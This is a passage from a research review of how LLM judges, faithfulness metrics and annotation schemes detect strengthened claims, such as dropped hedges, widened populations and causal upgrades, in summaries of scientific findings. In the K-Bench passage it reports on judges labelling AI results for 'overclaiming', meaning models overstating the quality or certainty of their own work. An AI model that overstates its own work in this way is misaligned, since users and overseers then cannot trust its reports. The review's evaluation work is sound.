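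The benchmark scores each model by its "competence floor", the lower of its accuracy on questions where the right answer is yes and its accuracy on questions where the right answer is no. A model that always answers yes has a floor of 0 because it gets every question in the second group wrong, although its overall accuracy may look respectable. Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above chance.

A judge with a fixed preference for one answer would make different errors depending on how the question is phrased. A judge that leans towards yes will pass strengthened claims when asked "Does the source support this claim?" and reject faithful ones when asked "Does this claim overstate the source?" In the benchmark, accuracy on questions with the same meaning differed by up to 64 percentage points depending on how the questions expressed negation.

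These are bare logic questions, and a judge that has a source and a summary and can reason before answering may do better. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) tested an earlier set of 29 models on inferences with "if", "might" and "must". All of them made some basic mistakes, but they made fewer when asked to reason step by step. Larger models generally did better too.

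### Would a more specific rubric help?

The obvious remedy is to give the judge a rubric for checking whether the summary has dropped a hedge, extended the finding to more people or turned an association into a cause. None of these experiments compares the same judge with and without such a rubric, but they suggest what might go wrong.

A judge may detect a change but not count it as an error. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the prompt for the model that checked the edits named hedge removal and population widening. An early version of their procedure kept an edit only if this model classified it as widening the claim. The model rejected all 12 of the commitment edits that had passed the other checks, and each time its output identified the change but described it as unimportant. A rubric would therefore need both to have the judge check for missing hedges and to state that a missing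 hedge is an error.

Judges may also differ in how they apply the same instruction. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out 178 real requests from users of a scientific AI service. Three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.5, assessed all 1,602 results against a written rubric. The rubric included the label "overclaiming" for a final answer that overstated the quality, completeness or certainty of the work.

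At least one judge applied the label to 54.4% of the results, at least two judges to 26.9%, and all three to only 12.9%. About half of the results with the label got it from a single judge. The judges also scored eight qualities from 0 to 10, and they agreed least on how to rank the results for honesty and calibration.

This disagreement doesn't show which judge was right. No person scored any of the results, and two of the judges were also among the nine models under test. The label also covers how a model overstated its own work, not how it restated a source. Brueckner and colleagues all work for K-Dense, the company that runs the service, though it made none of the models. Even so, scoring "overclaiming" in general requires much more judgment than checking whether the source's "may" is still in the summary.

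Having the judge finish its notes before scoring might also help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that signs of confidence swayed judges even when the summaries were identical. They compared two remedies. In the first, the judge reasoned through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing a summary. In the second, it wrote notes on each of these with quotations from the source, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer change. Locking the notes before scoring made the judges much less susceptible to irrelevant cues.

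That is an improvement in invariance, which doesn't guarantee better sensitivity. None of the four criteria mentions hedges, populations or causes. A judge that had to quote the source's exact wording would at least have the "may" in its quotation when it scored the summary, but Tapwal and colleagues didn't design their experiment to test whether that helps.

Combining several verdicts is another common remedy for unreliable judges. Chen and colleagues predict that it would make verdicts steadier but no more sensitive, though they haven't tested this. If most judges miss a dropped hedge, a majority vote will miss it too.

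Lee, Hwang and colleagues tried several ways of prompting their judges. Some reduced the penalty for hedging, but none removed it.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer and larger models probably do better, but the evidence is patchy. In the experiments with hedged answers, the larger Llama model lost 3 percentage points and the smaller one lost 47. But size didn't reliably predict the results, since GPT-4o lost 19 points while GPT-4 Turbo gained 2. All five judges in those experiments date from 2023 and 2024.

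Chen and colleagues used more recent models, but from the cheaper end of their makers' ranges. The models' results varied widely, from 9% to 56%, which suggests that the choice of judge matters a great deal. The benchmark of probability words also mostly uses models with downloadable weights, with only a few closed ones for reference. *K-Bench* used much stronger judges, but it has no human labels, so we can't tell whether they were more accurate.

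The most encouraging evidence is Zyskind's finding that the best models of late 2026 recognise most of their own overstatements. Those models were given the papers and asked a direct question, advantages that the judges in Chen and colleagues' experiment may have lacked. No one has yet tested whether these models would also catch a single missing "may" during a routine check of a whole summary.

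## Why did benchmark scores not reveal the gap?

None of the main faithfulness benchmarks reports how many strengthened claims a metric catches. They combine these claims with every other kind of error in a single score, so a metric can miss them all and still score well. Some strengthened claims may be labeled "faithful", in which case a metric loses points for flagging them.

A faithfulness benchmark is a collection of source texts and restatements, with a human verdict on each restatement. Developers score a metric by how often it agrees with those verdicts. The score depends on which errors the restatements contain and on what the annotators counted as an error.

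### How the benchmarks label strengthened claims

FRANK has the most detailed labels of the benchmarks discussed here. To build it, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three crowdworkers judged whether each sentence was factual and sorted any errors into seven categories or "other". No category is specific to strengthened claims, but the definitions have room for all three kinds:

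| Change | Likely category | Wording of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | Circumstance error | "location, time, manner, direction, modality" |
| Widened population | Entity error, or circumstance error | "The primary arguments (or their attributes) of the predicate are wrong" |
| Causal upgrade | Relation error | "The predicate in the summary statement is inconsistent with the source article" |

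Words such as "may" and "must" express modality. Strengthening a claim into a causal one could also be a "discourse link error" if the summary joins two separate statements with a word such as "because".

The crowdworkers may not have applied the categories this way. The short description of a circumstance error mentions only location and time. Pagnoni and colleagues also tested workers' attention with altered sentences, which contained an added negation, a swapped pronoun, text from another article or scrambled words. A worker could pass these checks without noticing a hedge. Even if workers did mark dropped hedges as circumstance errors, the published totals don't separate them from wrong dates and places.

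AggreFact keeps less detail, since its main label is only consistent or inconsistent. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) built it from nine datasets of news summaries, including FRANK, in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*. For a separate analysis, they surveyed 16 error types from earlier work, none specific to certainty or scope, and merged most of them into noun-phrase errors and predicate errors. Their definition of a predicate error includes words "that closely relate to the verb", which would cover "may". But they converted all of FRANK's circumstance errors to noun-phrase errors, so a dropped "may" could end up in either group.

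One of the nine datasets had a label for omissions, and Tang and colleagues counted summaries with that label as consistent. If an annotator had marked a missing "may" or "over 65" as an omission, AggreFact would label the strengthened summary consistent.

LLM-AggreFact, introduced in *MiniCheck*, combines ten datasets and includes material on science and healthcare. Most of its claims come from recent language models, and nobody inserted errors artificially. Each claim has a source document and is labeled supported or unsupported, with no error type. It was therefore up to the annotators of the original datasets whether a dropped hedge made a claim unsupported. *Verify with Caution* (2025), a critique of faithfulness metrics, relies on these labels and explicitly assumes they are accurate.

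In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked such labels on 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, most of them part of LLM-AggreFact. They found that 6.7% of the examples had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. They sorted the ambiguous examples by cause, with a category for numerical precision (such as whether "1000" is an acceptable restatement of "1000.3") but none for certainty, population or causation.

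Two steps in their procedure could have hidden strengthened claims. Before checking the labels, they removed claims that closely matched a passage in the source, because these seemed too easy to verify. A claim that differs from its source only by a missing "may" is a close match, so this filter may have removed some of the hardest cases. People then rechecked an example only if at least one of four language models disagreed with its label. If the original annotator and all four models missed a dropped hedge, the claim would have kept its "supported" label.

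### Fifteen errors in a thousand claims

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 claims, of which 300 are unfaithful, and 15 of those 300 are strengthened. These numbers are invented. A metric judges every claim correctly except the 15 strengthened ones, which it passes. Its recall, the share of unfaithful claims it catches, is 285 out of 300, or 95%. Many benchmarks report balanced accuracy, which averages recall with the share of faithful claims that the metric passes:

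$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{285}{300} + \frac{700}{700}\right) = 97.5\%$$

Missing every strengthened claim lowers the metric's recall by 5 points but its balanced accuracy by only 2.5 points. The best score in *MiniCheck*'s original comparison was GPT-4's 75.3%, so this metric would score 22 points higher.

The loss is even smaller for a less accurate metric. A metric that catches 80% of all unfaithful claims and passes 80% of faithful ones scores 80%. If it catches none of the strengthened claims but still catches 80% of the other errors, it scores 78%. A developer can't tell from that score which errors account for the two-point drop.

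The result is worse if the annotators missed the strengthened claims too, because the benchmark would then rank the better metric lower. It would list 285 claims as unfaithful and 715 as faithful. A metric that passed all 15 strengthened claims would score 100%, while one that correctly rejected them would score about 99%, because those rejections would count as false alarms.

There seems to be no published count of strengthened claims in these benchmarks. Strengthened claims could be much more common in summaries of research than in this example, since Peters and Chin-Yee found that models often overgeneralise. If 150 of the 300 unfaithful claims were strengthened, missing them all would lower balanced accuracy by 25 points, which would be hard to overlook.

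### Can surface features predict the labels?

Chen and colleagues wanted to explain why earlier work hadn't noticed that judges miss most strengthened claims. They suggest that the benchmarks were too easy to pass without understanding the text. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict benchmark labels from features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. Each program saw two answers to the same prompt and predicted which one the benchmark preferred, so guessing would be right half the time:

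| Benchmark | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | 67.4% |

The fifth benchmark tested, HelpSteer2, rates answers individually, so the 55–67% range covers only the other four. In RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time.

These percentages don't apply to faithfulness benchmarks, because all five sets record which answers people or dataset designers preferred, not whether a source supports a claim. The closest evidence on faithfulness comes from Ramprasad and Wallace, who found that metrics do worse when surface features point to the wrong verdict. This suggests that faithfulness benchmarks also contain many examples a metric can get right from surface features alone, but it doesn't provide a comparable percentage.

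Even for judge benchmarks, the explanation is incomplete. Chen and colleagues predicted that the benchmarks would be especially poor at revealing missed changes in commitment, but they couldn't test this because none of the five sets labels which pairs differ in commitment or scope. This lack of labels is a simpler reason why nobody noticed the problem, and it applies to faithfulness benchmarks too.

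### Strict and lenient verifiers

The score also depends on how much support a metric requires for a claim. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in one set of AI research assistants' answers with five verifiers, programs that judge whether a passage supports a claim. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% under the most lenient verifier to about 18% under the strictest.

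Most of that difference came from strict verifiers rejecting good citations. Goo and colleagues showed this with 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a set of scientific claims that people had labelled:

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
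| DeBERTa NLI model | 25% | 97% |

These figures give AttrScore-3B a balanced accuracy of 72% and GPT-4o 69%. The scores are close, but AttrScore-3B accepts almost half of the unsupported claims, while GPT-4o rejects more than half of the supported ones. Much of this difference comes from the verifiers' thresholds. Goo and colleagues found that AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and the DeBERTa model separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well when compared across all thresholds.

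*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found similar strictness on SciFact, where 41.4% of a verifier's mistakes came from rejecting claims that the source did not explicitly state in full. On LLM-AggreFact, the most common mistake was relying too much on shared words, which is the error most likely to let a strengthened claim through. So a threshold that suits one dataset can be wrong for another.

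Goo and colleagues showed that a threshold set on one kind of example can work much less well on another. They set a threshold to catch 90% of unsupported citations, using examples that paired a claim with an irrelevant passage from the same paper. The same threshold caught only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims, which were paired with passages on the right topic. Strengthened claims are even closer to their sources, so they would probably be harder still to catch. Developers who want a metric to catch strengthened claims need to set its threshold on examples of them and check how many faithful claims it then rejects.

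### Should strengthened claims count for more?

One can reasonably argue for leaving the benchmarks as they are, because a benchmark should reflect the errors that models actually make. The claims in LLM-AggreFact come from real use, and in FRANK the most common errors were wrong entities and information that wasn't in the article. An invented drug name can also do more harm than a missing "may". Filling a benchmark with dropped hedges could favour metrics that detect them but miss more dangerous mistakes.

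The argument from frequency holds only for the kind of text in the benchmark. AggreFact consists entirely of news summaries, many generated by outdated models, and Tang and colleagues recommended adding other subjects, including medical evidence. A developer choosing a metric for medical summaries shouldn't assume that strengthening is as rare there as in news.

These benchmarks don't measure how severe an error is. Balanced accuracy gives every unfaithful claim the same weight, whether it misstates a footballer's age or the effect of a drug. Pagnoni and colleagues noted that factual errors differ in importance, and Ramprasad and Wallace called for benchmarks that measure severity. Such a benchmark might give some strengthened claims more weight, since a dropped hedge in a treatment recommendation can matter more than an invented detail elsewhere.

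Benchmarks could keep their overall score if they also reported recall for strengthened claims separately. Tang and colleagues reported recall for each of their own error types, and it varied widely. On one set of news summaries, the question-answering metric QAFactEval caught 79% of those with invented noun phrases and 52% of those with misrepresented predicates. On another set, it caught 55% and 75%, respectively.

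The 15 strengthened claims in the invented benchmark are too few to give a reliable separate recall figure. If a metric caught 8 of them, its recall would be 53%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 75%. The benchmark would need many more examples, and their labels would be harder to settle than most because annotators often disagree about certainty and causation.

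## How have researchers graded causal strength and certainty?

Researchers who study science news usually grade each claim on an ordered scale, then compare the news report's grade with that of the paper it covers. If the report's grade is higher, the claim has become stronger. Most of the scales cover either causal strength or certainty, not both. Small teams of trained coders have agreed on the grades far more often than crowdworkers have. The main faithfulness benchmarks don't include labels of this kind.

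### Papers, press releases and news

Sumner and colleagues asked whether exaggeration in health news starts with journalists or with the universities that brief them. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them, and 668 news stories. In each text they coded the advice it gave, the strength of its causal claims, and whether it applied results from animals or cells to people. Coding one paper with its press release and news took three to four hours.

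Their causal scale has seven levels. Here it is with the falls example in place of their own, strongest first:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Cause | The drug reduces falls. |
| Can cause | The drug can reduce falls. |
| Conditional cause | The drug might reduce falls. |
| Ambiguous | The drug is linked to fewer falls. |
| Correlational | The drug is associated with fewer falls. |
| No relation | The drug is not associated with falls. |
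| No statement | The study looked at falls among older people. |

The coders graded a press release or news story on its title and first two sentences, because news puts its main claims first. They graded a paper on its abstract and discussion. A stronger statement overrode a weaker one, so they graded a paper with "associated with" in the abstract and "reduces" in the discussion as making the causal claim. This makes the test lenient towards the press release, because the paper is graded on its strongest wording.

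The comparison then gives any change a direction:

$$d = \text{level}(\text{report}) - \text{level}(\text{paper})$$

The report makes a stronger claim when $d$ is positive and a weaker one when $d$ is negative. A single entailment test can't make this distinction. The subtraction works only if both texts make a claim about the same two things, and Sumner and colleagues made no comparison when either text lacked such a claim. They also limited this part of the analysis to observational research, where a causal claim is hard to justify.

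Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study under the same title with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. These are the shares of texts that went further than the paper:

| | Press releases, 2011 | Press releases, 2014–15 | News, 2011 | News, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 51% | 36% | 55% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 27% | 39% | 49% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 21% | 47% | 33% |

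The causal results were the most consistent across the two studies. When a press release overstated the causal claim, so did 81% of the news stories in the first study and 82% in the second, compared with 18% and 16% when it didn't. Both studies are observational, so they can't prove that press releases cause the exaggeration in the news, though journalists rely heavily on them.

The results for advice didn't hold up, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice was the reason. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add a warning not to eat too much of it. The coding rule counts that warning as exaggerated advice because it doesn't appear in the paper. A higher grade therefore doesn't always mean a worse report, although the causal scale is less prone to this problem.

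*Determining the Credibility of Science Communication* (Augenstein, 2021) uses one of the pairs from these studies, about the game rock paper scissors, as an example of an exaggerated claim. The abstract reports that a rock or scissors gesture by a player who couldn't see "was predictive of an imitative response by the sighted player". According to the press release, players imitate one another without realising it, "significantly increasing the chance" of a draw. The causal scale records the change from "predictive of" to "increasing", but it has no place to record that the press release also left out which gestures and which players the result concerned.

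### What the paper can and can't settle

Grading a claim against the paper tests whether it is faithful to the paper, not whether it is true. Sumner and colleagues didn't judge whether stronger claims were scientifically justified, because they weren't experts in every field. They accepted that some papers may be too cautious, but thought it more likely that papers already claim as much as the evidence allows, or more.

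*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a 2026 pilot study, compared the wording of papers about the inner workings of AI models with the methods those papers used. It looked for claims that could be read as causally stronger than the method supports. In 16 papers that trace which parts of a model produce a behaviour, an average of 64% of claims had this gap. The main annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the study interprets the gap as a sign of unsettled vocabulary in the field, not of untrustworthy findings. A summary that copied one of these claims exactly would be faithful to the paper but would still overstate what the paper's method supports.

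The two baselines can also give different results for a hedge. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that an added qualification may correct an overclaim, keep a real limitation, or introduce a doubt that the source never raised. All three lower the grade, and telling them apart requires checking the evidence behind the claim.

### The falls example on a four-level scale

Yu, Li and Wang (2019), in *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings*, reduced the scale to four levels and applied it to single sentences. They took 3,126 sentences from the conclusions of health abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, and labelled each one by these definitions:

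- **No relationship:** the sentence mentions neither a correlation nor a cause. Sentences about a study's limitations go here too.
- **Correlational:** it describes an association without stating a cause.
- **Conditional causal:** one variable changes the other, but with an element of doubt, as in "might contribute to".
- **Direct causal:** one variable changes the other, with no such doubt.

The versions of the falls sentence would get these labels:

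| Version | Label |
|---|---|
| Source: "In adults over 65, daily use of the drug may be associated with fewer falls." | Correlational |
| Dropped hedge: "… is associated with fewer falls." | Correlational |
| Widened population: "In adults, …" | Correlational |
| "… may reduce falls." | Conditional causal |
| Causal upgrade: "… reduces falls." | Direct causal |

The scale shows only the causal upgrade because it has a separate level for a hedged cause but none for a hedged association. "May be associated" and "is associated" therefore get the same label. The seven-level scale has the same gap. Both scales also combine the type of relation and the writer's certainty in a single order. They place a confident association below a hedged cause, so changing "is associated with" to "may reduce" could count as strengthening even though the writer now sounds less sure.

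These scales also handle negative claims poorly. Changing "unlikely to damage the liver" to "does not damage the liver" strengthens the claim, but a coder using a seven-level scale would probably label both "no relation". And if a news story denies an association that a paper reports, the story gets a lower grade, just as it would if the journalist had only been more cautious.

### Which levels do readers tell apart?

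The levels follow the logic of the wording, and readers may not. Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, ran four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how far one thing caused the other. The participants distinguished three groups:

- direct statements of cause, such as "makes" and "increases"
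- "can" statements, such as "can increase"
- everything weaker, including "might cause", "linked" and "associated with"

They drew no consistent distinctions within the last group. They would therefore read "The drug might reduce falls" and "The drug is associated with fewer falls" much alike, although only the first mentions a cause. This fits Gershman and Ullman's finding that people infer causes from statements of association.

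Adams and colleagues then reanalysed the 2011 data without counting moves within the weakest group as exaggeration. About a fifth of articles still counted as exaggerated, according to Fradera (2017), who summarised the work for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*. Bratton and colleagues note that the narrower definition necessarily lowered the rates, but that the link between press releases and news remained.

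Other researchers have merged levels for similar reasons. Buhse, Rahn and colleagues (2018) used a five-level German scale for medical news in *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*. According to Bratton and colleagues, the team combined "ambiguous" with "correlational" after pilot testing. The team's raters still found that 45% of headlines used stronger causal wording than the papers. *Claims of causality in health news*, a later trial of press release wording, used only two levels, "strongly causal" and "cautious".

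The choice of scale hardly matters for the causal upgrade as defined here, because going from "associated with" or "may reduce" to "reduces" crosses a boundary on every one of these scales. Ordinary readers also notice that boundary. The step from "associated with" to "may reduce" is disputed. Coders who record these as separate levels can merge them later, but splitting a merged level would mean reading the texts again.

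### Grading certainty

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, graded commitment and left causation aside. Their annotators read about 2,200 findings, half from news stories and half from abstracts, and rated how certain each one sounded on a six-point scale. In a separate round they looked for six aspects of the finding and marked each as absent, certain or uncertain. Adapted to the falls example, uncertainty about each aspect might look like this:

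| Aspect | Uncertain wording |
|---|---|
| Number | "Approximately 400 people took part." |
| Extent | "The drug moderately reduced falls." |
| Probability | "The drug may be associated with fewer falls." |
| Condition | "The drug would prevent falls if patients could tolerate it." |
| Framing | "We suspect that the drug reduces falls." |
| Suggestion | "Older patients probably need the drug." |

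Under this scheme, deleting "may" from the falls sentence changes the probability aspect from uncertain to certain, and should also raise the overall rating. Overall ratings were much lower when a sentence expressed doubt about probability or about a suggestion, but doubt about a number or an extent made little difference. The scheme can miss a change from "is associated with" to "reduces", because the two may sound equally certain.

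The ratings also show that counting hedges is not enough to measure certainty. The number of hedges in a finding correlated only moderately with its certainty (0.55 in absolute value). Annotators gave an average of 1.0, the bottom of the scale, to a statement that disrupted body clocks "might be linked with an increased risk of cancer", which has one hedge. They gave 1.5 to "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which has no hedges from the standard list. A sentence about liquid-repellent surfaces contained four words from that list, including "apparent" and "rather", but scored 4.0.

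Agreement was good for this kind of task. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.67 for the overall ratings and averaged 0.57 for the aspects. To reach this agreement, Pei and Jurgens gave recruits an hour of training, kept only those whose labels closely matched their own, and put them through four more rounds of practice and discussion. Both figures come from the first 1,000 findings, which were chosen so that half contained hedges, giving the annotators a wide range of certainty to tell apart. The annotators worked independently on the remaining 1,200 findings.

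Pei and Jurgens then used a model trained on these ratings to compare 6,586 findings in abstracts with their counterparts in the news. On average, the news versions scored slightly lower for certainty, whereas some earlier studies had found that journalists make uncertain findings sound more certain. In one abstract, for example, being bullied "increases the risk" of certain sleep disorders, while in the news version it "may increase" the risk. But the average difference was about 0.03 of a point on the six-point scale, too small to matter to a reader, so the comparison is better evidence against a large general rise in certainty than for a fall.

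Some of the pairs show that a certainty grade can miss a contradiction. One abstract reported a higher risk of hip fracture only in short-term users of a type of stomach drug (PPIs), and no association for long-term use. The matched news sentence was "Long-term ppi use may increase the risk of hip fracture." The news sentence is less certain because it is more hedged, but it also contradicts the paper.

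### Finding two versions of the same claim

Comparing grades makes sense only when both texts report the same finding. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, therefore divides the problem into two steps: identifying texts that discuss the same information, then measuring how the information changes between them. Pei and Jurgens had handled the first step by counting shared words. When they checked 70 of their pairs by hand, 63 concerned the same finding.

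*Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei and colleagues, 2022) introduced SPICED, a dataset for that step. It contains 6,000 pairs, each matching a finding from a paper with a sentence from a news story or a tweet. For 3,600 of the pairs, people with a degree in a relevant field rated how similar the information in the two findings was, from 1 ("completely different") to 5 ("completely the same"), and the average became the pair's information matching score. The other 2,400 pairs were so clearly alike or unlike that a program assigned the score.

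The score measures how far two sentences report the same finding. Swapping the sentences doesn't change it, and Wright and colleagues state that their labels don't depend on whether either sentence entails the other. They also told raters to ignore phrases such as "The scientists show…", which add little information about the finding but can indicate how strongly the writer commits to it. One pair scored 4.4 even though the news sentence added that the men reported committing relatively fewer crimes. A high score therefore shows that two claims are worth comparing, but not whether one is stronger.

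### Four dimensions in 800 pairs

The scheme with the widest coverage comes from *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024), which labels 800 pairs from SPICED for causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. Its opening example shows why separate labels are useful. A paper had found a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and unhealthy dieting in adolescents, and the report warned that parents who talk to their kids about weight could cause eating disorders. The causal claim became stronger and the population wider, while "could" made the whole statement less certain, but the seven-level scale would record these changes as a single move upwards.

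Wührl and colleagues first asked people to label all four dimensions together, but agreement was very low, so they set up a separate task for each. Three crowdworkers with a relevant degree labelled each item for causality, certainty and generality. A statistical model then combined their answers, giving more weight to workers who seemed reliable. For sensationalism, people picked the most and least sensational of four findings.

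| Dimension | Task | Agreement | Rose in news | Rose in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | Label one finding: causation, correlation, explicitly no relation, or none stated | κ = 0.21 | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| Certainty | Rate one finding on four points | κ = 0.20, ρ = 0.44 | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| Generality | Say which of two findings is more general | κ = 0.20 | 42.5% | 67.4% |
| Sensationalism | Choose the most and least sensational of four | ρ = 0.44 | 39.6% | 50.6% |

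Cohen's kappa (κ) is the share of cases on which two people agree, corrected for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Sumner's coders agreed 91% of the time and had a mean kappa of 0.88. The crowdworkers' 0.2 is much closer to chance. Spearman's ρ measures how similarly two sets of ratings rank the items. For sensationalism, it compares scores from two halves of the annotations, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the one for certainty.

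The causal rate is well below the 39–49% that the two press release studies found for news, but it measures something different. Wührl and colleagues included every type of study, so many of the papers may already have made causal claims. They also counted a rise only when a correlation, or an explicit statement of no relation, became a causal claim. Under their instructions, "Tiredness might be caused by lack of vitamin D" counts as causation, so a change from "may reduce" to "reduces" could register only as a change in certainty.

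### How much of the change is noise?

With agreement this low, some of the apparent changes must be labelling errors. Suppose a news story copies a paper's finding word for word. Each version has an 80% chance of getting the right certainty label, and errors are spread evenly across the other three labels. The two versions will get different labels about 35% of the time. In half of those cases, or about 17% of all pairs, the story will seem more certain than the paper.

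The numbers in that example are invented, and combining three people's answers removes some of the error. Still, the share of rises is hard to interpret without the share of falls, since random errors produce both equally often when the texts match. In the 800 pairs, the level of certainty changed in 60% and rose in 33%, so it must have fallen in about 27%, only 6 points less. When Wührl and colleagues merged the four levels into two, 15% of the certain findings became uncertain and 13% of the uncertain ones became certain. Together with Pei and Jurgens's result, this is weak evidence that reports written by people raise certainty overall, though many individual reports may still do so.

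The direction is clearer for generality. Tweets were more general than the paper in 67.4% of pairs and less general in 16.5%, a gap that random errors can't easily explain. The figures for news were 42.5% and 28.5%. However, the label doesn't show what became more general. It covers outcomes as well as populations, so changing "reduced risk of stroke" to "health benefits" counts.

The choice of pairs also affects the rates. Wührl and colleagues used only pairs with a matching score above 4, which removed reports that strayed far from the paper. They also excluded pairs that SPICED marks as easy because the two sentences are almost identical. This second exclusion removed faithful copies, so the rates probably overstate how often reports change a finding. It also removed any report that differed from its source by a single "may", the case a faithfulness metric is most likely to miss.

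### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Unit | Scale | Rated singly or in pairs | Direction of change | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues | Main claim of a text | Seven causal levels | Singly | Yes, by comparing levels | Mean κ = 0.88 |
| Bratton and colleagues | Main claim of a text | Same seven levels | Singly | Yes, by comparing levels | Two coders reached consensus |
| Yu and colleagues | Sentence | Four causal levels | Singly | Not recorded, but levels can be compared | κ = 0.98 |
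| Pei and Jurgens | Finding | Six-point certainty, plus six aspects | Singly | Yes, by comparing ratings | α = 0.67 and 0.57 |
| SPICED | Two findings | Five-point similarity | In pairs | No | α = 0.52–0.57 |
| Wührl and colleagues: causality | Finding | Four relations | Singly | Yes, by comparing labels | κ = 0.21 |
| Wührl and colleagues: certainty | Finding | Four-point certainty | Singly | Yes, by comparing ratings | κ = 0.20 |
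| Wührl and colleagues: generality | Two findings | More general, less general or same | In pairs | Yes, directly | κ = 0.20 |

The evidence behind the highest agreement figures is more limited than it seems. Sumner and colleagues double-coded about a quarter of their texts, and their kappa is an average, so agreement on the causal scale alone may have been higher or lower. Yu and colleagues measured agreement on 30 abstracts, after which one annotator with a background in linguistics labelled the rest and took doubtful cases to the team. A kappa of 0.98 shows that two people who share an understanding of the rules can apply them almost identically, but not that people without that shared understanding would.

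### Why do people disagree?

Some of the disagreement comes from unclear instructions. In the certainty task, the crowdworkers' guidelines gave "Overconsumption of sugar can cause diabetes" as an example of "somewhat uncertain" and "Sunscreen can prevent skin cancer" as an example of "somewhat certain". The two sentences have the same form and the same hedge, so a careful worker could defend either label for "The drug can reduce falls". *ClimateCause* (2026), a dataset of causal statements from climate reports, had a similar problem. Two annotators agreed perfectly on whether each of 11 statements involved causation, but their agreement on a relation's target was slightly worse than chance. When they discussed their disagreements, they found that most came from vague guidelines or unfamiliar abbreviations, and each usually accepted the other's answer once it was explained.

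The type of text matters too. Yu and colleagues labelled conclusions from structured abstracts, where authors often use stock phrases such as "was associated with". Wührl and colleagues gave people tweets, news sentences and isolated sentences from papers in four disciplines. Chen and colleagues' annotators compared two versions of the same sentence and agreed on about 85% of pairs. That figure isn't corrected for chance, but it suggests that people can judge a change in strength fairly well when little else has changed.

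Kappa also falls when most items belong in the same category. Suppose two people each call 80% of findings "certain" and agree on 75% of all findings. Chance alone would give 68% agreement, so their kappa is only 0.22. If each had called half the findings certain, the same 75% agreement would give a kappa of 0.50. Most of the findings in the 800 pairs were fairly certain, whereas Pei and Jurgens had balanced their first batch, so this effect may explain part of the gap between the two results.

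Some disagreement also comes from real differences between readers. *Modeling Public Perceptions of Science in Media* (2025) reports an average alpha of 0.11 when people rated their impressions of 1,506 science news articles, and attributes the low agreement to subjectivity. Wührl and colleagues make the same argument about sensationalism, since one person may find any news about Covid vaccines more dramatic than another does without either being wrong. The argument is weaker for causality, because whether a sentence claims a cause depends mostly on its words. Still, Adams and colleagues' results suggest that many people don't separate "might cause" from "associated with" unless someone has taught them to.

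People seem to disagree partly about where one certainty level ends and the next begins. The crowdworkers barely agreed on exact labels (κ = 0.20), but their ratings put findings in a moderately similar order (ρ = 0.44). One person may call a finding "certain" when another would call it "somewhat certain". Having the same person rate both versions of a claim would cancel out some of that difference. It wouldn't remove all disagreement, since people saw both versions in the generality task and its kappa was no better.

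Lack of training or attention is a simpler explanation for some of the errors. The crowdworkers had a page of instructions and about 13 minutes for a batch of 12 items, compared with an hour of training and four rounds of practice in Pei and Jurgens's study. Even experts overlook overstatement when they aren't looking for it. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites a 1998 experiment in which 203 reviewers received a paper with deliberate errors, and 68% missed its unsupported conclusions.

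Nobody has separated these explanations, because each project changed the texts, the instructions and the annotators at once. The evidence suggests that instructions and training matter more for causal claims, where small teams have reached near-perfect agreement, and that real differences matter more for sensationalism. Certainty falls somewhere in between. Giving Wührl and colleagues' 800 pairs to coders trained on one clear set of rules would be a direct test. If kappa for causality stayed near 0.2, the texts would be the likely cause of the disagreement, and a benchmark built on them would need to record the spread of answers instead of a single correct label.

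## How have researchers coded widened populations and generic claims?

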